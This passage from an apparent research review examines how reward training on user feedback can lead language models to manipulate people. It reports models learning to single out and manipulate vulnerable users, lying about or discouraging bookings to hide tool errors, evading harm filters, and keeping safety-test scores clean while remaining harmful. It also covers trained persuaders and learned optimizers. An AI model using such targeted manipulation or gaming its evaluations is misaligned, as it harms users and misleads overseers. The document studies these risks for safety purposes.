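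These texts are weak evidence of planning, even though they look like plans. The model had learned whom to encourage without writing any reasoning, so the written arguments can't explain how it learned. They may be justifications for a reply the model was already likely to give. Its instructions also included repeated requests for deeper motives, because its explanations were otherwise vague. In the scratchpad, though, the model sometimes correctly named the trait that set vulnerable users apart, which nobody had trained it to do. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about what the model was computing.

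### Why safety training and filtering sometimes backfired

The researchers tried to prevent the manipulation by adding examples from standard safety datasets to every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

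Another approach was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about reservations. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that the filter had let through.

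Ordinary tests also failed to detect the problem. Training on user approval often left the model's scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test unchanged. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference from the original model's. One would expect this from a policy that responds to a cue, since the test questions don't contain the cue.

### Later experiments and real feedback

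Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies and half didn't. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat the vulnerable half, and compared this gap with the size of the model:

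| Setting | How vulnerability showed | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Stated in notes about the user | −0.84 |
| Action advice | A writing style that sought validation | +0.81 |
| Political questions | A writing style that sounded ideologically entrenched | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer when the prompt stated that a user was vulnerable, but targeted users more when they had to infer vulnerability from writing style. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also added notes about vulnerability and removed the differences in style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but also exploit subtle signals better.

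The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five replies to the same prompt and reinforced the better ones, so a model could only learn what it already said fairly often. The earlier method drew its training data from the extremes of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to be included. Safety training made harmful replies rarer at the start. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became highly exploitative in therapy conversations, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

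Models didn't always need to be harmful to win approval. In the two advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to score higher, and in therapy talk, the larger models earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful. The results may not carry over to the most capable models, which are far larger than any in the study.

Companies already train chatbots on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts when users of the Meta AI chatbot will react to a reply with "Love". The developers combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and noticed that it sometimes penalized justified refusals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another production chatbot, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After a failed experiment,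 that chatbot's developers stopped training directly on predicted user reactions and used them only as one factor in ranking candidate replies.

### How a network infers traits from text

A trained policy can target only those differences between users that its network detects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences that a language model makes about its user during an interaction. It traces the neurons involved when a model has to state the gender of a user who has mentioned going to the gym and lifting heavy weights.

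A network represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, and each layer updates them using the words that came before. If certain people favour certain words, the activations can carry information about who is writing. This information is useful for predicting text, because a teenager and a retired lawyer will probably continue a sentence differently. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations $h$ and estimates the probability that the writer has some trait:

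$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from texts whose writers' traits are known. Later layers of the network can compute similar weighted sums, so training can make a reply depend on whatever a probe can find. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The colour experiment provides evidence of use, because the model's advice changed with the cue.

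Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B and predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy. They took this as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy could be achieved from the wording alone. A simple classifier that counted words and short strings of letters, without a language model, reached 92–98%. The probes' scores therefore don't show that the model infers anything beyond the wording, though they don't rule it out.

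This result suggests that a policy might need only simple verbal cues to target someone, not a rich picture of the person. But the conversations were synthetic. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had played users with a given trait, so the text displayed the trait by design. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, depending on the trait.

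Real people seem harder to profile. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on real conversation histories and found that they beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but their performance was low. Writing style may be a better cue than what people say about themselves. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes were more than 96% accurate through most of the network at detecting whether a prompt used language associated with women or men, but never more than 72% accurate at detecting the gender of the name at the end of the message.

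Models can also use what they infer without mentioning it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that two models sometimes didn't mention a user's age even when their answers showed that they had retained it.

All of these probes were for demographic traits, which are poor indicators of vulnerability to manipulation. If people in some age group were three times as likely as average to be vulnerable, knowing that a user belonged to it would raise the probability from 2% to 6%, far below the 55% required in the invented example. A policy would have to combine many such cues or find a much more specific one, such as a user asking for permission to relapse.

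### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Experiments with people have mostly tested whether an AI persuades better when it has information about its listener. In the experiments with 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. The first put the person's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The second fine-tuned the model on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third gave the same data to the reward model that chose among candidate replies.

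Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with an effect of 8.5 points without it. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The fine-tuned model learned in training how to use personal data, while the reward model predicted how each reply would affect the particular person, yet their gains were similar. Predicting reactions at runtime had no obvious advantage for targeting, although one would be hard to detect with gains this small.

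In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 people in the United States debate a social or political question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with GPT-4 or another person. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

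With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents who lacked it. The odds of higher agreement after the debate were 81% greater (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, the odds were 22% greater with GPT-4 than with human opponents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human opponents didn't benefit from the information.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personalization than without it (P = 0.04), but this result came from a calculation error. The *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, reports that personalization raised the odds by 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128% (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that personal information helped GPT-4.

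The corrected result is compatible with both a large benefit and the small one that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in a far larger sample. If the benefits did differ, one possible reason is that Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. Picking the fact that matters to a particular listener is less important when a system can send dozens of facts. Measures of GPT-4's writing style were very similar with and without the personal information, so any tailoring must have been in the choice of arguments.

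### Tailoring arguments and finding susceptible people

These experiments measured how well AI tailors its arguments. The AI had to argue for an assigned position with everyone it talked to, and personal information could only help it choose what to say. The model that Williams and colleagues trained instead identified the people who were susceptible to manipulation and manipulated only them.

A system can gain from finding susceptible people even when tailoring its message to each person is useless. Suppose that facts move trusting people by 12 points and wary people by 6, while stories move trusting people by 9 and wary people by 4. Facts work better on both groups, so the system gains nothing by choosing between facts and stories for each person. But facts move trusting people twice as far. A fraudster with limited time would gain a lot by knowing who they are, and so would a chatbot that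 loses approval whenever a wary person notices the manipulation.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalization works only if people differ in which messages persuade them, and they interpret their small effect as evidence that these differences are small. This is a reasonable conclusion about how most people respond to political arguments, but the effect is weaker evidence about rare vulnerabilities because an average doesn't show how an effect is distributed. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved 0.43 points more, or that 2% of people moved 21.5 points more and personalization made no difference to the rest. The study also didn't let the AI choose whom to persuade.

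A policy also can't target as finely when a vulnerability is rare. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a training round of 160 conversations includes about three of them. If one user in a million has some weakness, that weakness will probably never appear in training, so the policy can learn a response to it only by generalizing from other people. Williams and colleagues expect targeted manipulation to get worse if companies train separate parameters for each user, since one person's feedback could then shape the model's behaviour towards that person alone. Without per-user training, a policy can target an individual only through cues that person shares with others.

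## How well can a trained policy adapt to the person and the situation?

A policy that recognizes people only by the cues they share with others will misjudge some of them. How much this matters depends on how well the policy adapts. A chatbot can respond to what a person says during the conversation, and it may also cope with kinds of people and topics that were not in its training data. Its developers can also retrain it on new conversations to change how the next version behaves.

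A trained policy can adapt to a person's replies without planning at runtime, even though its parameters stay fixed during the conversation. Its input is the whole conversation so far, and training can teach it to respond differently to different histories.

### Learning to ask first

When the alarm-selling chatbot can't tell anxious customers from sceptical ones, sending everyone the same message sells to 35% of customers, whichever message it uses. First asking a question that reveals the customer's type raises this to 50%, provided that everyone answers. A planner that looks two turns ahead would ask the question, but a trained policy has to learn to ask it, and whether it does depends on how much reward training credits to the question.

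Let $p$ be the probability that the policy opens with the question. As with the flattering chatbot, the average change in the logit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta\, p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{ask}} - R_{\text{tell}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ask}}$ is the average reward credited to opening with the question, and $R_{\text{tell}}$ is the average reward credited to opening with a sales message. If training rewards whole conversations, the two values are 0.50 and 0.35, so the policy learns to ask. If training rewards only the customer's immediate reaction, the question gets no reward, because nobody buys an alarm in reply to a question. $R_{\text{ask}} - R_{\text{tell}}$ is then −0.35, and the policy stops asking. Many training methods fall in between because they discount later rewards. If a sale one turn later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of an immediate sale, asking earns more reward only when $0.5\gamma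 > 0.35$, or $\gamma > 0.7$.

Rewarding whole conversations may still not be enough, because a question helps only if the policy can use the answer. Let $u$ be the probability that the policy sends the better message after getting the answer. Its sales rate after asking is $0.2 + 0.3u$. An untrained policy picks at random ($u = 0.5$), so it sells to 35% of customers whether it asks or not. If the question annoys 10% of customers into leaving, the rate after asking starts at 31.5%, so training at first discourages questions. Asking raises sales only once $u$ passes about 0.63. The policy learns to use answers only from conversations where it asks, so if it stops asking too soon, its sales rate stays at 35%.

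Research on clarifying questions, though unrelated to persuasion, supports the basic point about rewards. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) found that models learned to ask better questions when the training labels took the next turn into account than when they covered a single turn. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards each question for the information it draws out and adds an estimate of its later benefits, which the immediate reward ignores. An immediate reward can also work if it measures the right thing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores each question by how well it elicits the missing fact, and uses a bonus at the end of the conversation to teach the model when to ask. Similar training could teach a model to ask about hidden preferences, which o3 rarely did in MindGames.

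### Learning to learn about a partner

A failed message also provides information. Suppose the chatbot can send two messages and no questions, and each message has its usual chance of success regardless of what came before. It sends the urgent message, and the customer doesn't buy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this customer is anxious falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 31\%$$

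After the first urgent message fails, a second would sell 25% of the time and the evidence would sell 37% of the time. Training that rewards a sale from either message therefore teaches the policy to switch after a failure. It then sells to 59% of customers overall, compared with 51.5% if it repeats the urgent message. The policy switches out of a habit learned in training, without calculating any of these probabilities.

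*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) gives a general explanation of why a trained policy can adapt. A network trained on many mazes, instead of just one, learns a strategy for exploring new mazes rather than a single route. If the network has a memory, training on many tasks pushes it towards behaving as if it had a probabilistic model and updated it by Bayes' rule, which the paper describes as amortizing the inference.

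Two papers had already shown this effect in reinforcement learning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a network whose internal activity comes to carry out a learning procedure that can differ sharply from the one that trained it. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) trained a network slowly over many tasks, after which it learned new tasks quickly. It stored what it learned about a new task in its activations, without changing its parameters.

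In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close such networks get to ideal inference on 14 simple tasks for which the best possible strategy is known. In four of these, called "bandit" tasks, the network repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying both against using the one that looks better. A seller choosing between two pitches for a regular customer has the same problem. The trained networks' results were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal strategy. The researchers could also translate the networks' internal states into the records the ideal strategy keeps, such as how often each option had succeeded, and recover nearly the same behaviour.

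Adapting to a person is much more complicated than choosing between two options with fixed payoffs. Mikulik and colleagues point out that in harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the best strategy, or training may not find it. Still, their result shows that a policy can adapt without planning.

Partners in a conversation also adapt, and a policy can learn to exploit this. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. A player gets a higher reward in any single round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent trained against many randomly generated strategies learned to identify each opponent from its moves and switch to the best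 response within a single game.

The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. It exploited the frozen agent's readiness to adapt and pushed it into cooperating on unfair terms. The paper's main result is that two extorting agents ended up cooperating when they trained against each other.

The agents in these tests simulated continuations of the game before each move, so they were partly planning. But Weis and colleagues report similar results for agents trained with a method that uses no simulation. This suggests that a policy can learn to steer an adaptive partner without planning, at least in a game with two moves.

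### A persuader trained on changing beliefs

The most direct evidence about persuasion comes from Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, to persuade simulated listeners who had hidden reasons for resisting. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, played the listeners. Each listener resisted in one of four ways:

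- Entrenched belief: the listener is sure of a view and wants evidence.
- Identity threat: the view is part of how the listener sees himself or herself, and changing it would mean losing face.
- Autonomy resistance: the listener dislikes pressure, however good the argument.
- Ambivalent avoidance: the listener has conflicting motives and puts off deciding.

In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. Her strongest argument is that the hospital needs the change for its accreditation, but any hint of an administrative motive makes him resist more. She isn't told about this resistance and has to discover it from his replies.

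A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which messages helped. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the listener's attitude after every reply. They copied the conversation so far and asked the listener model three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it had become more open to the proposal. They then discarded the copy, so the questions never entered the conversation. For question $k$ after turn $t$, the score is the model's probability of answering yes minus its probability of answering no:

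$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}$$

The listener's overall belief $B_t$ is the average of the three scores, and the reward for a turn is half the change in it:

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

Over a whole conversation these rewards add up to $(B_T - B_0)/2$, where $T$ is the last turn, so the persuader can't earn more by prolonging it. The persuader also received a reward for the outcome, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and between −2 and +2 points from a language model that judged its strategy.

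After training, the persuader saw only the conversation, and nothing compared or scored its possible replies. This makes it a learned persuader. Liu and colleagues tested it on 120 new scenarios against untrained models and against ablations, which are versions trained with part of the reward removed:

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
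| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, untrained | 25.0% | 35.8% | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, untrained | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Trained on outcome | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on outcome and judge | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on belief changes | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained on all three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

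The fully trained model did far better than any of the others, and it needed fewer turns than it had before training in persuasion (5.7 compared with 8.1). The result depends heavily on how much weight is given to belief changes. Doubling that weight lowered full acceptance from 52.5% to 25.0% at the same point in training.

One conversation shows this adaptation. A lab manager wanted a senior scientist to replicate a result before publishing it, and the scientist resisted pressure of any kind. In its first two messages, the persuader asked about his concern and reframed the request, with almost no effect. It then proposed a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, which produced most of the total change in belief. Next it left the decision to him, and he accepted one turn later.

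The trained model opened by asking about the listener's concerns roughly 80% of the time, then moved on to plans and requests for a decision. Liu and colleagues say it learned this structure purely through training, without instructions about the order. But the experiment doesn't show that reward alone would produce the habit, because every persuader's instructions began their advice on strategy with "Diagnose first", and the judge also rewarded asking before arguing.

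Asking questions may not have been what got listeners to accept, either. Across 5,108 messages, questions about the listener's concerns had the strongest positive link with belief change but no significant link with acceptance. Details about who would do what, and by when, had the strongest link with acceptance, an increase of 16.4 percentage points. The trained model's main advantage over GPT-5.6 Luna was in getting listeners to commit. It got twice as many full acceptances, but moved listeners' measured beliefs only slightly further (to +0.67 compared with +0.63, on a scale from −1 to +1).

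Some of this advantage may come from having learned the simulator's rules. The listener had instructions to make no decision until the persuader had made a concrete request, and to accept fully only when every important concern was resolved. A persuader that learned to make specific requests and settle concerns one by one would do well under these rules. It might also do well with people, but the study had no human participants.

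### Do the skills transfer to other listeners?

Liu and colleagues also tested the persuader on two listener models that it had never met in training, using 60 of the scenarios. These are the rates of full acceptance:

| Listener | Trained Qwen3-4B as persuader | GPT-5.6 Luna as persuader | Claude Haiku 4.5 as persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 51.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 38.3% | 23.3% |
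| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 28.3% | 18.3% |

The persuader had learned more than the quirks of one listener. The scenarios also differed from those in training. For example, 95% had high stakes, compared with 48% in training. But the new listeners followed the same protocol, so this test can't show whether the persuader would succeed with someone who makes decisions differently. Which type of listener was hardest to persuade also depended on the model playing the listener. The persuader won full acceptance from only 12.5% of ambivalent listeners played by Qwen3-14B, but from 62.5% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna.

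*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* found a similar pattern with a simpler reward, which was how far a Llama listener moved on a seven-point agreement scale. After three rounds of conversation, training had raised the 3-billion-parameter persuader's average effect on this listener from 0.21 points to 0.38. With a Mistral listener that the persuader hadn't trained against, the shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67, and with a Qwen listener from 0.80 to 0.86. The choice of listener affected the size of the shift much more than training did. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, moved the Llama listener by 1.27 points.

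The gains after a single message were much smaller for the Llama listener. Training raised the average shift from −0.01 to 0.03, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.23. The paper attributes the larger effect of three rounds to models adapting their strategies. This is plausible, but three rounds also let a model make more arguments. Separating the two effects would require a persuader that sends three messages without seeing the replies.

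Whether such skills transfer to people depends on how closely the simulated listeners resemble real ones. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* gives a reason for doubt. It tested a "naive" persuader that only repeats at every turn that the claim is true or that it is false. When an ordinary language model played the listener, its belief moved more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. On whether governments should be allowed to censor the internet, for example, the listener's belief ended at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 after GPT-5's arguments, and at 0.92 after repetition. The naive persuader ranked second of six with this listener.

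The same researchers built another listener that stores its beliefs in an explicit probabilistic network and updates them after each argument. The naive persuader came last with this listener. A policy trained on the ordinary listener could thus learn to repeat itself, while one trained on this listener would learn to argue. Liu and colleagues guard against this error by instructing listeners to resist repeated arguments, but the persuader then learns the designers' beliefs about persuasion, including any mistaken ones.

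Another approach is to give the policy an explicit description of the listener and update that description during the conversation. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a fundraising policy that chooses among 27 strategies, such as praising the user or appealing to logic. After every exchange, a separate network estimates the listener's personality as a list of 81 numbers, which the policy receives as input. Policies with this information generally earned more reward. But the rewards were predictions, and the predictors explained only 1% to 16% of the variation in real outcomes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the estimates would help persuade anyone.

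### Where training offers no guide

The theory behind learned adaptation assumes that the new case belongs to the class of cases seen in training. Suppose this assumption fails for the alarm seller because customers hear that the deadline is fake, and the urgent message now sells to only 5% of anxious customers. Comparing two policies, each allowed two messages per customer, shows what can happen.

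The better-informed policy always received the customer's type in training. With anxious customers, it learned to send the urgent message and repeat it if it failed, because the message's 60% success rate was still better than the 30% for evidence. In the new situation, this sells to about 10% of them. The other policy never received the type, so it learned to try urgency and then switch to evidence, which now sells to about 34%. Sending the evidence twice would work best, at 51%, but neither policy has learned to do that. Uncertainty in training left the less informed policy with a habit that works better in a situation absent from training. Weis and colleagues saw a related effect in agents that were told which opponent they faced. These agents had no reason to learn to infer it, and they ended up in mutual defection.

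A planner can find the best strategy immediately if it knows the new sales rates. If it doesn't, it has to work with the knowledge it has. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in a driving simulation in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. A robot car has to move into the next lane because trucks block the road ahead, and a simulated human driver is coming up in that lane. The driver will slow down and make room only if the robot starts to merge, so to do well, the robot has to know that it can influence the driver.

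The researchers compared three approaches. The first was a planner with a theory of mind, which assumed that drivers pursue goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learned how much weight they give each goal. The second was a planner that used a neural network to predict the driver's movements, without assumptions about goals. The third learned a policy directly from reward, with no model of the driver.

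The planner with a theory of mind merged in front from the beginning, even though its data only showed the driver alone on the road, because it could infer that someone who wants to avoid a collision will brake. The planner with the neural network predicted that the driver wouldn't react, so it waited for the driver to pass. Collecting more data from its own driving didn't help, because it never tried to merge in front and so its data never showed the driver making room. To match the first planner, it needed examples of successful merges supplied by the researchers and about ten times as much data. The policy without a model needed several orders of magnitude more data than the planners and still did worse.

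The alarm-selling policy stops asking questions before it has learned to use the answers. Like the second planner, it doesn't try the action that would reveal what it is missing. Planning alone doesn't solve this problem. The first planner benefited from an assumption about people that also held in the new situation.

That assumption was exactly right in the first test because the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to match it. They then changed the driver in eight ways, such as making it short-sighted, prone to panic or aggressive. The planner with a theory of mind still did well, though partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so it merged and earned more reward than a planner with better predictions would have. Swamy and colleagues warn that the same kind of error could do harm in another task. The policy was also at a disadvantage because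 it had to learn how cars move as well, while the planners had this information from the start.

For persuasion, this suggests that planners have an advantage in new situations where ordinary assumptions about people still hold. Someone afraid of losing face will probably respond to a way of saving it, whether the subject is a sepsis protocol or a family quarrel. But a language model's general training text covers a vast number of such situations, so a trained policy may respond well to a subject missing from its persuasion training. The planner's advantage should be largest when people react in ways that neither the general text nor the training conversations reflect, provided the planner can find out what has changed.

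### Adapting through retraining

Developers rarely leave a policy fixed for long. They release one version, record how people react, and train the next version on the results. Each version may follow fixed habits, but repeated training selects for tactics that work. If the fake deadline stops producing sales, the next round of training makes it less common, without any version needing to reason about why it failed.

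The speed of this correction depends on how much the policy still varies its behaviour. Suppose the policy sends the urgent message to anxious customers with probability $p$. After the news spreads, urgency sells to 5% of them and evidence to 30%, so the average update changes the logit by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = -0.25\,\eta\, p(1-p)$$

With a learning rate of 1, a policy that starts at $p = 0.95$ takes about 100 average updates to fall to 50%. A policy that starts at $p = 0.99$ takes about 430 because it so rarely tries the evidence. Developers can speed up retraining by rewarding some variety, as Liu and colleagues did with a small bonus for less predictable replies, but the policy loses sales whenever it tries a worse message.

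Retraining also means that a learned persuader is no longer limited to a fixed range of training cases, because each version's behaviour affects which conversations the next version learns from. For example, if one version asks customers about their worries, many will describe them, and the next version can learn to use details that no earlier customer had mentioned.

Training may even produce a policy that exploits the way people adapt. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the new agent improved slowly through changes to its parameters and came to exploit the frozen agent, which adapted quickly within each game. A company that retrains a chatbot every month is in a similar position to the new agent, because its users adjust to the chatbot during each conversation. For example, if users become more trusting whenever the chatbot admits a small mistake, training for sales could teach it to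 admit small mistakes just before it asks for money. The analogy is imperfect because people, unlike the frozen agent, also learn between conversations and warn each other.

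## Can training build a planner, and how could one tell?

The trained policies discussed so far counted as learned persuaders because their developers gave them no search to run. But training strengthens whatever earns reward, and that could include a search inside the network. A chatbot rewarded only for sales might learn to choose among messages by predicting how customers would react to each, although nobody programmed it to.

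*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a model a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone can't settle whether a system fits this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. The alarm-selling policy is similar, since training found the messages that sell and the policy just sends them.

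A learned optimizer may also pursue something other than what training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for sales might search for messages that make customers say yes, whether or not they buy.

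### Why training might favour a search

A search is useful when situations vary too much for training to prepare a response to each one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose a policy faces $N$ situations, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit rules out half of the remaining options. It can spend some of this, $f(x)$, on building a search that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation the policy meets. It spends the rest on tuning habits, which it has to divide among the $N$ situations. The best strength for the search is then

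$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that stronger searches cost disproportionately more to build. (These figures are invented.)

| Situations ($N$) | Best search strength (bits) | Total per situation with search (bits) | Total with habits only (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The search is hardly worth building for two situations, but with twenty it doubles the total. Training only has to build the search once for it to help in every situation, while each habit helps in only one.

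Conversations with people vary enormously, but in the toy model this variety favours an internal search only if different conversations need different behaviour. If the same facts move almost everyone, as the small effects of personalization in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest, then $N$ is small for this purpose and habits are enough. The pressure towards search should be stronger when people have hidden reasons for resisting and each reason calls for a different approach. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people involves reasoning about beings who plan, and that a network that can do this may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan for itself.

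Training also has to be able to develop search through small improvements. A partly developed search procedure may earn no more reward than none, in which case training won't favour completing it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to favour habits, and the ability to store intermediate results to favour search. A chatbot that must answer instantly is therefore less likely to learn to plan than one that can write notes to itself.

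### Is there room for a search inside the network?

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge doubts that current networks could contain a powerful search. A search repeats similar steps many times and branches into alternatives, while a language model's network has a fixed number of layers, no loops and no built-in support for branching. He adds that larger networks or new designs might change his assessment. He also suggests that a model could spread a search over many passes by hiding intermediate results in the words it writes and using them in later passes. He thinks this would probably be hard to learn in ordinary text generation, but notes that scratchpads and external memory are meant to carry information forward to later passes.

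One commenter on the essay called this too confident, because nobody knows what design a direct optimizer needs and networks without loops can compute many different things. The commenter also argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to search. Another replied that so much training could have produced habits that merely look goal-directed. A third noticed that GPT-4 wrote better code when it described a plan first, which suggests it could not explore many possibilities in a single pass.

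The reply about habits is right that good imitation can't show whether a network plans. Researchers have to look inside networks to find out, and they have found the clearest evidence of planning in networks that play games.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each had one best line of play, which included at least Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move.

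The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Leela keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so they could replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activations for the square where Leela's next move would land sharply reduced the odds of the correct first move, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify Leela's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

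A search compares alternatives, so looking ahead along one line is not yet a search. Jenner and colleagues did not test for such comparison, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though these signs were weak and varied greatly with the type of position.

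These results count against the strongest version of Millidge's argument, since 15 layers were enough for some look-ahead and apparently some comparison. But they don't show that a network can run a powerful search internally. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, adding an external search still raised Leela's rating by more than 500 points.

Finding look-ahead inside a network also doesn't show that look-ahead determines the network's output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela would have played after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and steering the network against this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A persuader could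 likewise predict that a lie would work and still tell the truth because another learned preference overrode the prediction.

Training on reward alone can produce a planner, at least in a puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban from reward, without a model of the game. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers found plans in the agent's internal activity, and altering those plans changed its moves. The plans emerged during training together with an ability to play better with extra computing time. The agent's method resembled a search from both ends of the problem at once.

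Unlike chess and Sokoban, which have fixed rules, persuasion requires predicting another person. The evidence from the chess studies is weakest on whether the network predicts its opponent's reply. Disrupting the square of that reply had little effect by itself, although Cruz's probes suggest that the network did represent the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been obvious in these puzzles.

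### Planning a rhyme

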